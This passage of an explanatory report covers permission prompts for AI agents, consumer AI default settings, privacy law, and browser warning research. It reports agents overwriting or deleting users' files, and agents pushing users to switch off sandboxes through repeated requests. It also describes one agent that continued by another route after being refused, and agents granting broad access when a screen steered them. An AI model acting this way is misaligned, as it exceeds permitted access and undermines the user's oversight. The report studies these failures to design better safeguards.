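People stopped 60% of overreach in Yan's experiment and 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, while Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 prompts. Seven of the 18 requests should have been refused, so participants regularly practiced refusing, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command. Yan's prompts also described consequences in ordinary words, such as "Read your recent bank transactions", which anyone can judge without knowing how to program.

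Another experiment shows how much the content of an approval prompt matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to review, half of which broke a limit the user had set. In one case, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, and the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent copied raw invoices into the file several steps earlier.

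| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limit and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

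Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per version, its advantage over the full log could be due to chance. People also took about twice as long to answer the better prompts as the short one.

Even with the short description, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, far more than the 17% that Anthropic's testers stopped early in their sessions. So the wording is probably only part of the explanation, and the number of prompts people see and how many deserve a refusal also matter a good deal. None of these experiments varied the wording and the number of prompts separately. They also measured different things, since a lounge pass is partly a matter of taste, unlike a dangerous command.

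### Damage to files and the use of undo

Prompts fail in real work too. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing access to files. Of these, 207 described incidents with confirmed harm or demonstrated attacks, and the others described weaknesses that had not yet caused damage. In the 207 reports, agents most often overwrote files (44%) or deleted them (39%), and the rest involved leaked secrets. The harm reached outside the project folder in 42% of cases. Where the outcome was known, 40% of losses were at least partly permanent, and only 31% were easy to reverse.

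In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31 reports, some of which may be among those 80, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files. For example, someone who approves a setup script approves whatever the script contains. The reports can't show how often agents cause damage or which permission design is safest, because people post about disasters but rarely about prompts that prevented them.

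Sandboxes contributed to 41 of the reports. Some blocked legitimate work, such as running tests, and the agent then asked to run the command without the sandbox. After enough of these requests, people turned the sandbox off. Sandboxes also did not protect the files inside them, which the agent could still delete.

Zhong and colleagues propose asking users for fewer approvals beforehand and making mistakes reversible. They built a file system that shows the agent what each command changed and keeps the agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also destroyed files. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it without help. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal. The user could still reject the changes at the end, but the researchers did not test whether users would notice the damage.

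On 112 routine tasks, this system interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and both completed nearly all the tasks. Restoring files can't undo an agent reading a password or sending a letter, so the system still asks the user before the agent opens files outside the project.

### How practitioners decide what to allow

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). About a third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and the volunteers may care more about permissions than most. Anthropic's test suggests that people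 who think they read carefully still miss a lot.

About three quarters of practitioners said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 98% were more willing to allow an action that only reads. Most would never give an agent access to sensitive data (62%) or full administrator rights (56%). Yan's participants rarely chose "never", but they were judging much broader categories. A rule about "administrator rights" is easier to settle in advance than one about "deleting something", which covers both junk mail and the only copy of a contract.

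Some researchers want agents to learn permissions from the user's past approvals. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, collected permission choices from 205 people and built a model that predicted them with 85.1% accuracy. But these people often gave an agent more or less access than it should have had, and a model that predicts their choices well will reproduce their mistakes. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so a model that always predicted "approve" would be 97% accurate without blocking any actions.

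A refusal can be ambiguous as well. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach.

### Choosing by reversibility and reach

The insurer can use different designs for different actions its agent takes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. It first applies the rules for refusing actions, then the rules for allowing them, and sends any action that neither covers to a person. Reach, meaning whose money, data or systems an action affects, is a practical stand-in for damage because a deployer can usually determine it in advance.

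| | Stays in the agent's workspace | Reaches customers, money or shared systems |
|---|---|---|
| **The insurer can undo it** | Let it run and keep a log, as when the agent edits a draft reply | Use automated review and allow time to cancel, as when the agent changes a customer's contact details |
| **Nobody can undo it** | Make a copy first, as when the agent deletes old drafts | Ask a person or refuse, as when the agent pays a refund or sends medical records |

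It makes sense to limit the agent's access before adding any prompts, because those limits work even when nobody is paying attention. An agent that can open only the current complaint can't leak the others. Granting only the access that the task needs is called *least privilege*. Running an agent without any checks is reasonable only in a sandbox that holds no secrets and nothing the insurer needs to keep.

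Next, the insurer can delay actions so that users can cancel them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that for medium-risk actions the agent notify the user and wait, for instance 30 seconds, before acting. The insurer could hold every outgoing letter for ten minutes. The delay only helps if somebody reads the notifications, so a letter containing medical details should still wait for approval.

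The insurer should set standing rules for decisions it can make in advance. It could allow refunds below €20 to the account that paid the premium, and never allow the agent to change its own permissions. Automated review can cover the actions that no rule settles, as long as it blocks the clearly harmful ones and doesn't pass everything to a tired employee. Having someone approve the agent's plan is worthwhile when a task has many steps and an early mistake would spoil the rest, but the other checks still have to apply while the agent carries out the plan.

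The remaining prompts should be few enough for people to read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 200 actions a day for each complaint handler, and only ten are irreversible and reach a customer. Prompting for every action would take each handler nearly an hour a day, at the 16 seconds that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent on a short prompt. Ten fuller prompts at 33 seconds each would take about five and a half minutes. Each could state the consequence in one sentence, such as "This sends Ms Novak's medical report to a garage in Leeds", and let the handler refuse either just that letter or sending the report to anyone outside the company.

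## Default settings in consumer AI products

Employers can set up an AI tool before their staff use it, but members of the public get the vendor's default settings. Vendors know how many people keep each setting but seldom publish the numbers. OpenAI released some in August 2025, after changing how ChatGPT selects a model.

### When ChatGPT began choosing the model

ChatGPT has fast models and slower "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Before August 2025, people who wanted a reasoning model had to select it themselves. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-5, released on 7 August, became the default for all logged-in users, and software called a router determined whether each question needed reasoning.

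Three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on the paid Plus plan. Willison (2025) quoted the figures and remarked on how few people had used the old menu to upgrade. On Cohen's scale, the Plus increase is about 0.49 and the free increase at least 0.33, both below the 0.68 average for defaults. But these figures understate how many people kept the default, because someone who left the router on and asked only easy questions might never have reached a reasoning model.

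At the same time, OpenAI withdrew several older models from ChatGPT, including the popular GPT-4o (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). People were also curious about the new model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that on the Sunday after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back and raise the limits on reasoning. The higher limits came too late to explain much of the increase in the use of reasoning models. The default probably explains most of it, since Plus subscribers had already been paying for reasoning models and 93% of them didn't use one on a typical day.

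OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan on 11 December 2025, saying that it wanted to "maximize choice". The AI news site The Decoder, citing WIRED, reported that the router that did the switching had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Those models also cost OpenAI more to run. Plus and Pro subscribers lost automatic switching on 14 September 2026. By then, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) had announced a "Think" button for free users and a slider for paying ones, so extra reasoning is opt-in again.

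Altman's figures show that a default can more than triple the use of a feature, but not that it made anyone safer. OpenAI did not publish how often people received wrong or harmful answers before and after the change. The router did protect users in one way, by sending messages that showed signs of distress to models better able to handle them. Free users lost this protection too in December, though OpenAI said that its newer fast model did better on safety tests, which may well make up for the loss. When OpenAI removed the router for paying users, it kept automatic switching "for safety purposes". Separating a protection from a convenience feature in this way is safer, because the vendor may drop the feature when people get tired of waiting.

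A vendor can also change what a setting does without changing its name. In September 2025, OpenAI let subscribers choose how long GPT-5 reasoned, and replaced the longer "Extended" default on the Plus plan with a shorter one called "Standard". In January 2026, it shortened Standard further and accidentally shortened Extended too. It corrected that mistake on 4 February, but until then people who had chosen Extended got less reasoning than they had asked for.

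### Whether chats train the model

Most people probably never think about whether AI vendors use their conversations to train future models. This matters to employers too, because if an insurance company's employee pastes a customer's complaint into a free chatbot, the employee's personal settings determine what happens to it.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared 28 privacy policies and related documents from six chatbot developers. The table shows the developers' policies as of September 2025.

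| Developer | If the user changes nothing | Way to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chats may train models, after a change announced in August 2025 | A switch in the privacy settings |
| OpenAI | Chats may train models | An opt-out |
| Microsoft | Chats may train models | An opt-out |
| Google | Chats may train models | No clear route in the documents |
| Meta | Chats may train models | No clear route in the documents |
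| Amazon | The policies don't mention it, but a notice in the Nova chatbot says chats may help to improve AI models | None described |

These defaults cover consumer accounts. Anthropic's business products have separate terms, and OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default. In late 2025, Google's Gemini app had a switch for training on users' chats, but turning it off also stopped the app from saving past chats. People had to give up a useful feature to get more privacy.

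Defaults that let vendors train on users' chats mostly benefit the vendor, because real conversations are useful training data. A user may get a slightly better model later, but would get it without sharing their own chats if everyone else's were enough. AI vendors want users to keep the default, whereas the banks in Willis's overdraft case wanted customers to opt out, so the AI default is likely to be much stickier.

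Anthropic's change to its default for training on chats is the best documented. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, explains that Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if users opted in, but the new terms let it do so unless they opted out. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes the screen that told existing users about the change. The screen had a large black "Accept" button and a small switch for training, which was already on. Users had until 28 September 2025 to opt out. For those who agreed to training, Anthropic would keep chats for up to five years instead of 30 days.

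A *dark pattern*, or deceptive design, is an interface that steers people into a choice they might not otherwise make. The screen disclosed the training switch, and people could turn it off with one tap. But if they left it on, they also agreed to training when they clicked to accept the new terms, which most of us do without reading. A screen with two equally prominent buttons, "Allow training" and "Don't allow training", would have shown what people wanted.

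Experiments on cookie banners suggest how much this kind of design matters. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) reports an experiment that changed the banners 40 people saw while browsing. Moving the "reject" button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. People see cookie banners constantly and care little about most of them, so the effect on a chatbot's consent screen could be larger or smaller. None of the six developers appears to have published how many people opt out of training.

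Opting out later takes more effort. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, a user on a computer opens the menu under their name, then Settings, then Privacy, and turns off the "Help Improve our AI models" switch. The equivalent on the social network X takes five steps, according to Beignon, Thibault and Maudet's *Imposing AI* (2025). The researchers collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of new AI features in 53 apps over four months. AI buttons often had the best position on the screen, bright colours or animation. In the note-taking app Notion, they took up nearly a third of one toolbar. The switches for refusing training, where they existed, were often hidden among other settings, and the apps didn't tell users about them. Because the researchers gathered examples from their own apps and from people they knew, the collection can't show how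 common these designs are.

Four or five steps take less than a minute, but the greater obstacle is that people don't know the switch exists. In September 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a Privacy Center that explains how ChatGPT uses data and links to the relevant settings, which should help people who are already worried enough to open it.

An opt-out can also cover less than people expect. When someone turns Anthropic's setting off, the company stops using their old chats in future training runs, but it can't remove them from models it has already trained. It may also still train safety models on conversations that its safety software flags. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. An opted-out user who clicks thumbs down on a bad answer about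 an illness could therefore send Anthropic the conversation they wanted to keep out of training. Anthropic doesn't train on chats in Claude's incognito mode, but users have to remember to start each one that way.

### Protections for minors

A teenager has little reason to turn on a filter, and parents often don't know that one exists. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on by the end of 2022. OpenAI's first parental controls for ChatGPT, released in September 2025, had the same weakness, because either the parent or the teenager had to invite the other to connect their accounts, and the one invited had to accept.

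Once a parent and teenager connected their accounts, the teenager got stricter content filters automatically, and only the parent could turn them off. Parents could also block ChatGPT at certain hours, disable voice or image generation, and opt the teenager out of model training. The stricter defaults applied only to families who set up the connection.

In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting which accounts belonged to people under 18, using signals such as an account's age and the times of day it was active. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate version for users who the system estimated were under 18 or who gave an age between 13 and 17. It handles subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and explicit sexual content more cautiously, reminds users to take breaks and avoids romantic language. Teenagers don't have to do anything to get it, but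 parents still need to connect accounts to get the additional controls. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that OpenAI acknowledges its automated systems can make mistakes.

Mistakes in estimating users' ages limit what a default teenage version can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and that the system identifies 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. The teenage version would then contain 80 minors and 45 adults, and 20 minors would remain in the adult version. A wrongly flagged adult can leave the teenage version by proving their age with a selfie. The 20 minors have no reason to report the error and may prefer the adult version. A stricter system would find more minors but also ask more adults for a selfie.

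OpenAI has not said how many teenagers its system misses or how many adults it has misclassified. Instagram provides better figures on whether teenagers keep such settings. In September 2024 its owner, Meta, began moving all teenagers into Teen Accounts. According to Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts*, these accounts are private by default, strangers can't message them, and the app blurs images that may contain nudity. The app also mutes notifications from 22:00 to 07:00 and suggests closing it after 60 minutes a day. Teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen any of these settings.

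Meta reported in April 2025 that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds had kept the protections. That is far higher than the uptake of optional supervision, but the permission rule makes these settings much harder to change than an ordinary default. The figure also excludes teenagers who registered as adults. Meta says it asks for proof of age when a teenager tries to open a new account with an adult's date of birth, and is building software to find others.

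Even a setting that everyone keeps is useless if it doesn't work. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a report by the children's advocacy group Fairplay, describes tests of 47 of the 53 safety tools that Meta listed for Instagram. The testers, who included Arturo Béjar, a former senior engineer at Meta, created accounts for imaginary teenagers, leaving every default in place, and accounts for parents and for people trying to contact the teenagers. They then acted out a scenario for each tool.

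| Result | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worked as advertised | 8 | 17% |
| Reduced harm, but with notable limits | 9 | 19% |
| Ineffective or no longer available | 30 | 64% |

Alter (2025), in *Instagram Promised to Become Safer For Teens. Researchers Say It’s Not Working*, reports that adults could still message teenagers who didn't follow them. Instagram also recommended sexual, violent and self-harm posts that its filters were supposed to hide.

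Meta disputes the findings. The count gives every tool equal weight, and some of the 30 failures were tools that Meta had already discontinued. Tests like these can show that a protection can fail, but not how often it fails for real teenagers. A survey by other campaigning groups, which Alter also describes, comes closer to measuring that. Nearly 60% of 13- to 15-year-olds said they had encountered unsafe content and unwanted messages on Instagram in the past six months, and 56% of teenage users said they didn't report such things because they were "used to it now". Meta called that survey "deeply subjective" and said that teenagers in Teen Accounts see less sensitive content and get less unwanted contact. It didn't release data in response that would let outsiders check that claim.

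Meta has commercial reasons to keep teenagers on the app and to announce protections when legislators are considering new laws. That might explain why its list of safety tools is long and several of the most important ones didn't work. Fairplay and its partners want those laws passed, so they gain from finding failures, but they published their scoring rules. In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots.

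A parent or school choosing a chatbot can use the testers' method on a small scale. They can open an account with a teenager's age, keep the default settings, and ask the questions that worry them. They should also try an account with an adult's age, since claiming to be an adult is the easiest way around the protections.

### Features that record a person's activity

Microsoft quickly reversed the default setting for Recall, a feature that takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and makes the contents searchable, so someone can find a recipe or document they saw last month. When Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for a new range of laptops, it planned to have the feature on by default. Security researchers found that early versions kept the text from these pictures in an unencrypted database, which malicious software could copy.

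On 7 June, Microsoft said that Recall would be off unless people turned it on during setup. It also encrypted the data and required people to prove their identity, for example with their face or fingerprint, before searching it. Recall reached the public in April 2025, and users can remove it completely. Microsoft gains from Recall because it helps sell the new laptops. The company doesn't appear to have said how many people have turned Recall on.

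Recall also affects people who never chose it, because it can save the messages they send to someone who has it on. In May 2025, the messaging app Signal responded by blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default. Users can turn the block off after a warning, and some need to because it can interfere with screen readers for blind people. Only the person with the laptop can opt out of Recall, so Signal's default protected the people they were messaging, for whom Microsoft had provided no setting.

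OpenAI likewise left Computer History, a feature of ChatGPT's Mac app, off by default when it extended the feature to Europe in August 2026. OpenAI was less cautious with health data. ChatGPT's Health feature can read medical records and data from fitness apps that a user connects. Since 14 September 2026, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, which by default allows "low-risk actions". ChatGPT can therefore use the health data whenever the data seems relevant, though it still asks before sensitive actions such as emailing the data to someone.

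OpenAI made this the default because more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to allow it. Following the majority is often sensible because it saves most people a step, but up to 30% had chosen to be asked or had kept a setting that asked them. New users who want to be asked now have to find the setting under Settings > Plugins > Health. An unnecessary prompt takes a few seconds, but a person who didn't want ChatGPT to bring up a diagnosis can't undo having seen it, perhaps with someone looking over their shoulder. OpenAI could have asked every new user once, when they connected their records.

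### Public sharing of chats

ChatGPT conversations are private by default, but in July 2025 Fast Company found about 4,500 of them in Google's search results. Users had created a link to share a chat and then ticked a box that made it "discoverable". Some had evidently not understood what the box did, because the chats included details of their mental health and relationships. OpenAI removed the option within days and said it had given people too many chances to share things by accident.

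xAI's chatbot, Grok, didn't have a separate box. When a user pressed the share button, Grok published the chat on a page that search engines could find, without saying so. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. The two totals aren't a fair test of the designs, because nobody outside the companies knows how many chats people shared in each. It is still likely that an extra box stopped many people from publishing a chat they meant for one friend.

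Meta's AI app had a similar problem in June 2025. It kept chats private unless users pressed "share" and then "post", but some who did so seemed unaware that their medical or legal questions were appearing in a public feed. All three products had safe defaults, and people left them because they misunderstood the alternative. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar describe this kind of uninformed opt-out.

The vendor gains from public chats, which advertise the product and bring in visitors from search engines, but the person sharing usually wants to show something to a few people. A better default would limit a shared link to named recipients or make it expire, and the button for publishing a chat to the whole internet would be clearly labeled as doing that.

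OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, now partly protects shared chats by default. Anyone with the link can open a shared chat, but the shared copy leaves out the commands Codex ran and any passwords and keys it recognises. OpenAI warns users to check the rest, since file paths and images may remain. ChatGPT's new personal profiles are private unless their owners publish them.

### What the law requires of consumer defaults

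European law regulates some of these defaults. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to process only the personal data needed for each purpose, unless the person chooses otherwise. The rule covers how much data they collect, how long they keep it and who can see it. Organisations may not make personal data available to an unlimited number of people by default, so a chatbot that published every conversation unless users objected would break this rule.

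Regulators have used this article against social networks. In September 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million, partly because children's accounts had been public by default.

It is less clear how the GDPR applies to training on chats. The EU's highest court ruled in the Planet49 case in 2019 that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent. But companies can process data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests don't outweigh. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that developing AI models could qualify in some cases. People then have a right to object, which in practice is an opt-out. Article 25 still limits the data to what is necessary for the company's purpose, but a company that defines its purpose as improving a general model can argue that it needs a great deal.

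The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. The ban applies to services that distribute users' content to the public, such as Instagram, so it may not cover a private conversation with a chatbot. It also excludes practices that the GDPR or EU consumer law already covers. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, but this ban would rarely apply to a preselected privacy setting.

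The UK kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 25. Its Children's Code, in force since 2020, says that online services likely to be used by children should have high privacy settings by default unless they have a compelling reason not to. For consumers in general, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading and aggressive practices. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

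America has no general federal law on privacy defaults. The Federal Trade Commission acts against "unfair or deceptive" practices case by case, and its settlements sometimes set defaults for the company involved. In 2022, for example, the games company Epic agreed to turn off voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers in Fortnite. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

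California goes further than the federal government. Under its privacy law, agreement obtained through a dark pattern isn't valid consent. The state's rules also require "symmetry in choice", meaning that the more private option can't take longer to choose than the less private one, which anyone can check by counting steps. But the law's main opt-out covers the sale and sharing of personal data, so a company that trains its own model on its users' chats may not have to offer an opt-out. A separate California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to provide break reminders by default, at least every three hours, to users they know are minors.

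Together, these laws protect children's settings best and AI training settings least. A company that sells in all three places could meet most of the rules with one design. The design would keep recording and publishing off until the user turns them on, make the yes and no buttons the same size, and require the same number of steps for either choice. The company would also keep records of what users choose, in case a regulator asks whether they understood their choices.

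### When an AI agent does the clicking

People increasingly use AI agents to fill in forms and make bookings on websites. These websites also ask for permissions, such as access to one photo or the whole library, and many preselect the option that benefits the website's owner. A person using an agent may never see the screen where that choice is made.

*Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how the design of a permission screen affects the access an AI agent grants. Its benchmark, VAD-Bench, has tasks such as choosing a photo, sharing a location or checking out of a shop. In each task, the agent can grant the least access needed, grant broader access, or refuse. The researchers kept the tasks and permissions the same and changed only which option the screen emphasized, by highlighting it, preselecting it or both. They recorded whether the agent completed the task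 and, separately, whether it granted the least access needed.

The table gives the results for tasks with one permission. The first figure is the share of attempts with the correct permission, and the figure in brackets is the share in which the agent completed the task.

| What the screen did | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured no option | 82% (96%) | 72% (92%) | 88% (100%) |
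| Highlighted broad access | 40% (96%) | 20% (98%) | 64% (100%) |
| Preselected broad access | 38% (92%) | 12% (100%) | 46% (100%) |
| Highlighted and preselected broad access | 26% (98%) | 12% (100%) | 40% (100%) |
| Preselected minimal access | 96% (64%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |

With broad access both highlighted and preselected, the agents completed 98 to 100% of the tasks but chose the correct permission in only 12 to 40%. A user who checked only whether the agent had completed the task would notice nothing wrong. Preselection alone lowered correct choices by 42 to 60 percentage points compared with a neutral screen, while defaults shifted people's choices by about 27 points on average. The settings are very different, but the comparison gives no reason to think agents resist defaults better than people do.

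When minimal access was preselected, the two newer models chose the correct permission every time and completed every task. The oldest, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, chose correctly in 96% of attempts but completed only 64% of them. It may have got stuck because the right option was already selected and needed no click. Preselecting minimal access is therefore safer for people and newer agents, but website owners should also test it with older agents. Extra confirmation steps also made agents fail more often.

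When broad access was highlighted and preselected, telling the agents to grant only the permissions they needed raised GPT6-Luna's correct choices only from 40% to 56%, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 12% to 22%. Asking the agent to check its own choice brought GPT6-Luna to 98% but Qwen3.5-9B only to 26%.

Wang and colleagues got better results by adding a second check that never sees the screen. The agent lists the options as plain text, and a separate copy of the model decides from that text alone which one the task needs. The text leaves out highlighting and ticked boxes, so they can't steer the checker. If the agent and the checker disagree, both reconsider, and if they still disagree, the checker's answer is used. With this check, all three models chose the correct permission in 96 to 100% of attempts under the same conditions.

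The check worked less well when a task needed two permissions at once. GPT6-Luna still got both right every time with it, even on screens that favoured broad access, but Qwen3.5-9B never completed such a task with the correct permissions, either on those screens or on neutral ones. The researchers built both the check and the test websites, and real sites are messier. People who use an agent on real sites should periodically review the permissions it has granted and withdraw any that the task didn't need.

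## Warnings, confirmations and delays

Some risky actions have to stay available. An employee at the insurer sometimes needs to send a medical report outside the company, and someone browsing the web sometimes needs a site that the browser can't verify. Designers can't settle such cases in advance with a default, but they can add friction, such as a warning or a short wait, so that people check what they are about to do.

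Unlike sludge, this friction has a purpose, but it still takes up people's attention. It works best when people seldom see it, it affects only the risky option, and it appears at the moment of decision with something they can act on. A tool could meet all these conditions by displaying "This report is about Ms Novak, but the letter is addressed to Mr Hill. Change the recipient?" when an employee is about to send a letter. A permanent banner asking staff to take care with personal data would not meet any of them.

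### What browser warnings achieved

The best field evidence comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox. Malware and phishing warnings appear when a site is on a list of sites known to attack computers or steal passwords. A certificate warning appears when the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the real site. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked past.

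| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings in this study, although earlier laboratory studies had suggested that people ignore most security warnings. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, which took one click to dismiss, compared with three for Firefox's.

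The extra clicks in Firefox's certificate warning probably explain little of the gap between how often Firefox and Chrome users bypassed such warnings. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed them more often. Of the people who made the first two clicks on Firefox's certificate warning, 84% also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, and that further clicks rarely change their minds. Part of the gap arose because Firefox remembered sites that the user had accepted, so someone who visited such a site nine times saw one warning in Firefox but nine in Chrome.

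People clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, so a designer should put anything important in the main message.

Google then redesigned the warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, replaced the technical wording with a short, plain message. They also made the button for leaving the site bright blue and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". To separate the effects of wording and design, they showed different versions to users of Chrome's test releases in 2014:

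| Version | Share who heeded the warning |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design, grey background | 58.3% |
| New text, new design, yellow background | 53.3% |

Google released the grey version to everyone. The share of ordinary users who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later.

Few people understood the warning any better. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored it while checking email, and offered two answers. With the new text, 49% chose correctly, compared with 38% for the old text, so even the improved wording did no better than guessing. The design seems to have worked as a default does, by showing people which option the browser recommended. That is useful when the recommendation is right, but the researchers couldn't tell which warnings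 involved real attacks, so they measured how often people followed the warnings, not how much harm this prevented.

### How quickly people stop noticing

People respond less to something the more often they see it, which psychologists call *habituation*. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply after the second exposure and kept falling with more exposures. If attention falls that early, telling staff to concentrate is unlikely to help much.

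*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues) repeated the scans over five working days and tracked eye movements. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

The same team then tested students outside the laboratory. For three weeks, the students installed three apps a day on their own phones from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data, and used a quiz to check that they knew the list. The 102 students in the analysis saw about five permission warnings a day, and roughly a third of the warnings contained a forbidden request.

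At first, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%. A second group saw *polymorphic* warnings, whose colours, symbols or animation changed each time, and still refused 76%. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning cut the odds of refusal by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one.

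Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. But that was true of both groups, so it doesn't explain why the decline was smaller with the changing design.

The students' refusals fell within three weeks, while Chrome users heeded the redesigned certificate warning just as often after several months. The most likely reason is that most Chrome users saw no more than one certificate warning a month. Programmers who answer approval prompts from coding agents all day are more like the students. Changing a warning's appearance slows the decline, but showing it less often addresses the cause and also saves people time.

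### What false alarms cost

If a warning is right with probability *p*, the number of false alarms for each true one is:

*False alarms per true alarm = (1 − p) / p*

A warning that is right once in 200 times therefore interrupts people 199 times for nothing before it is useful once.

In an invented example, 100 of the insurer's employees send 20,000 letters a month, and 50 of those letters contain details about the wrong customer. A simple trigger warns about every letter that mentions more than one person. It flags 10,000 letters, including all 50 bad ones, so each employee sees about five warnings each working day, as the students did. A better trigger compares the names and policy numbers in the letter with the recipient's file and warns only if they don't match. It flags 500 letters, 45 of them bad, so each employee sees about one warning a week.

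Suppose each false alarm takes ten seconds, and employees heed 60% of the true warnings from the simple trigger and 80% of those from the better one.

| | Simple trigger | Better trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings per month | 10,000 | 500 |
| True warnings | 50 | 45 |
| False alarms per true warning | 199 | 10 |
| Staff time spent on false alarms | 27.6 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Bad letters stopped | 30 | 36 |
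| False alarms per bad letter stopped | 332 | 13 |

The better trigger misses five bad letters, so it stops more than the simple trigger only if people heed a larger share of its warnings. If they heeded the same 60% of true warnings, it would stop 27 letters, three fewer than the simple trigger. They would have to heed two thirds for it to stop as many. The insurer could accept a few missed letters to save more than 26 hours a month, as long as it does so knowingly.

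The better trigger wrongly flags only 2.3% of the good letters, but bad letters are so rare that even this trigger produces ten false alarms for every true one. Before adding any warning, a designer should estimate how often the danger occurs as well as how accurate the detector is.

People clicked past browsers' certificate warnings far more often than malware and phishing warnings. Akhawe and Felt describe the false alarm rate for malware and phishing warnings as negligible. But Wanner points out in *Improving SSL Warnings*, a blog post about Google's research, that most certificate errors come from mistakes by the people who run websites, and only a very small fraction are attacks. Many people may have learned that certificate warnings were usually wrong, in which case better wording would not have been enough.

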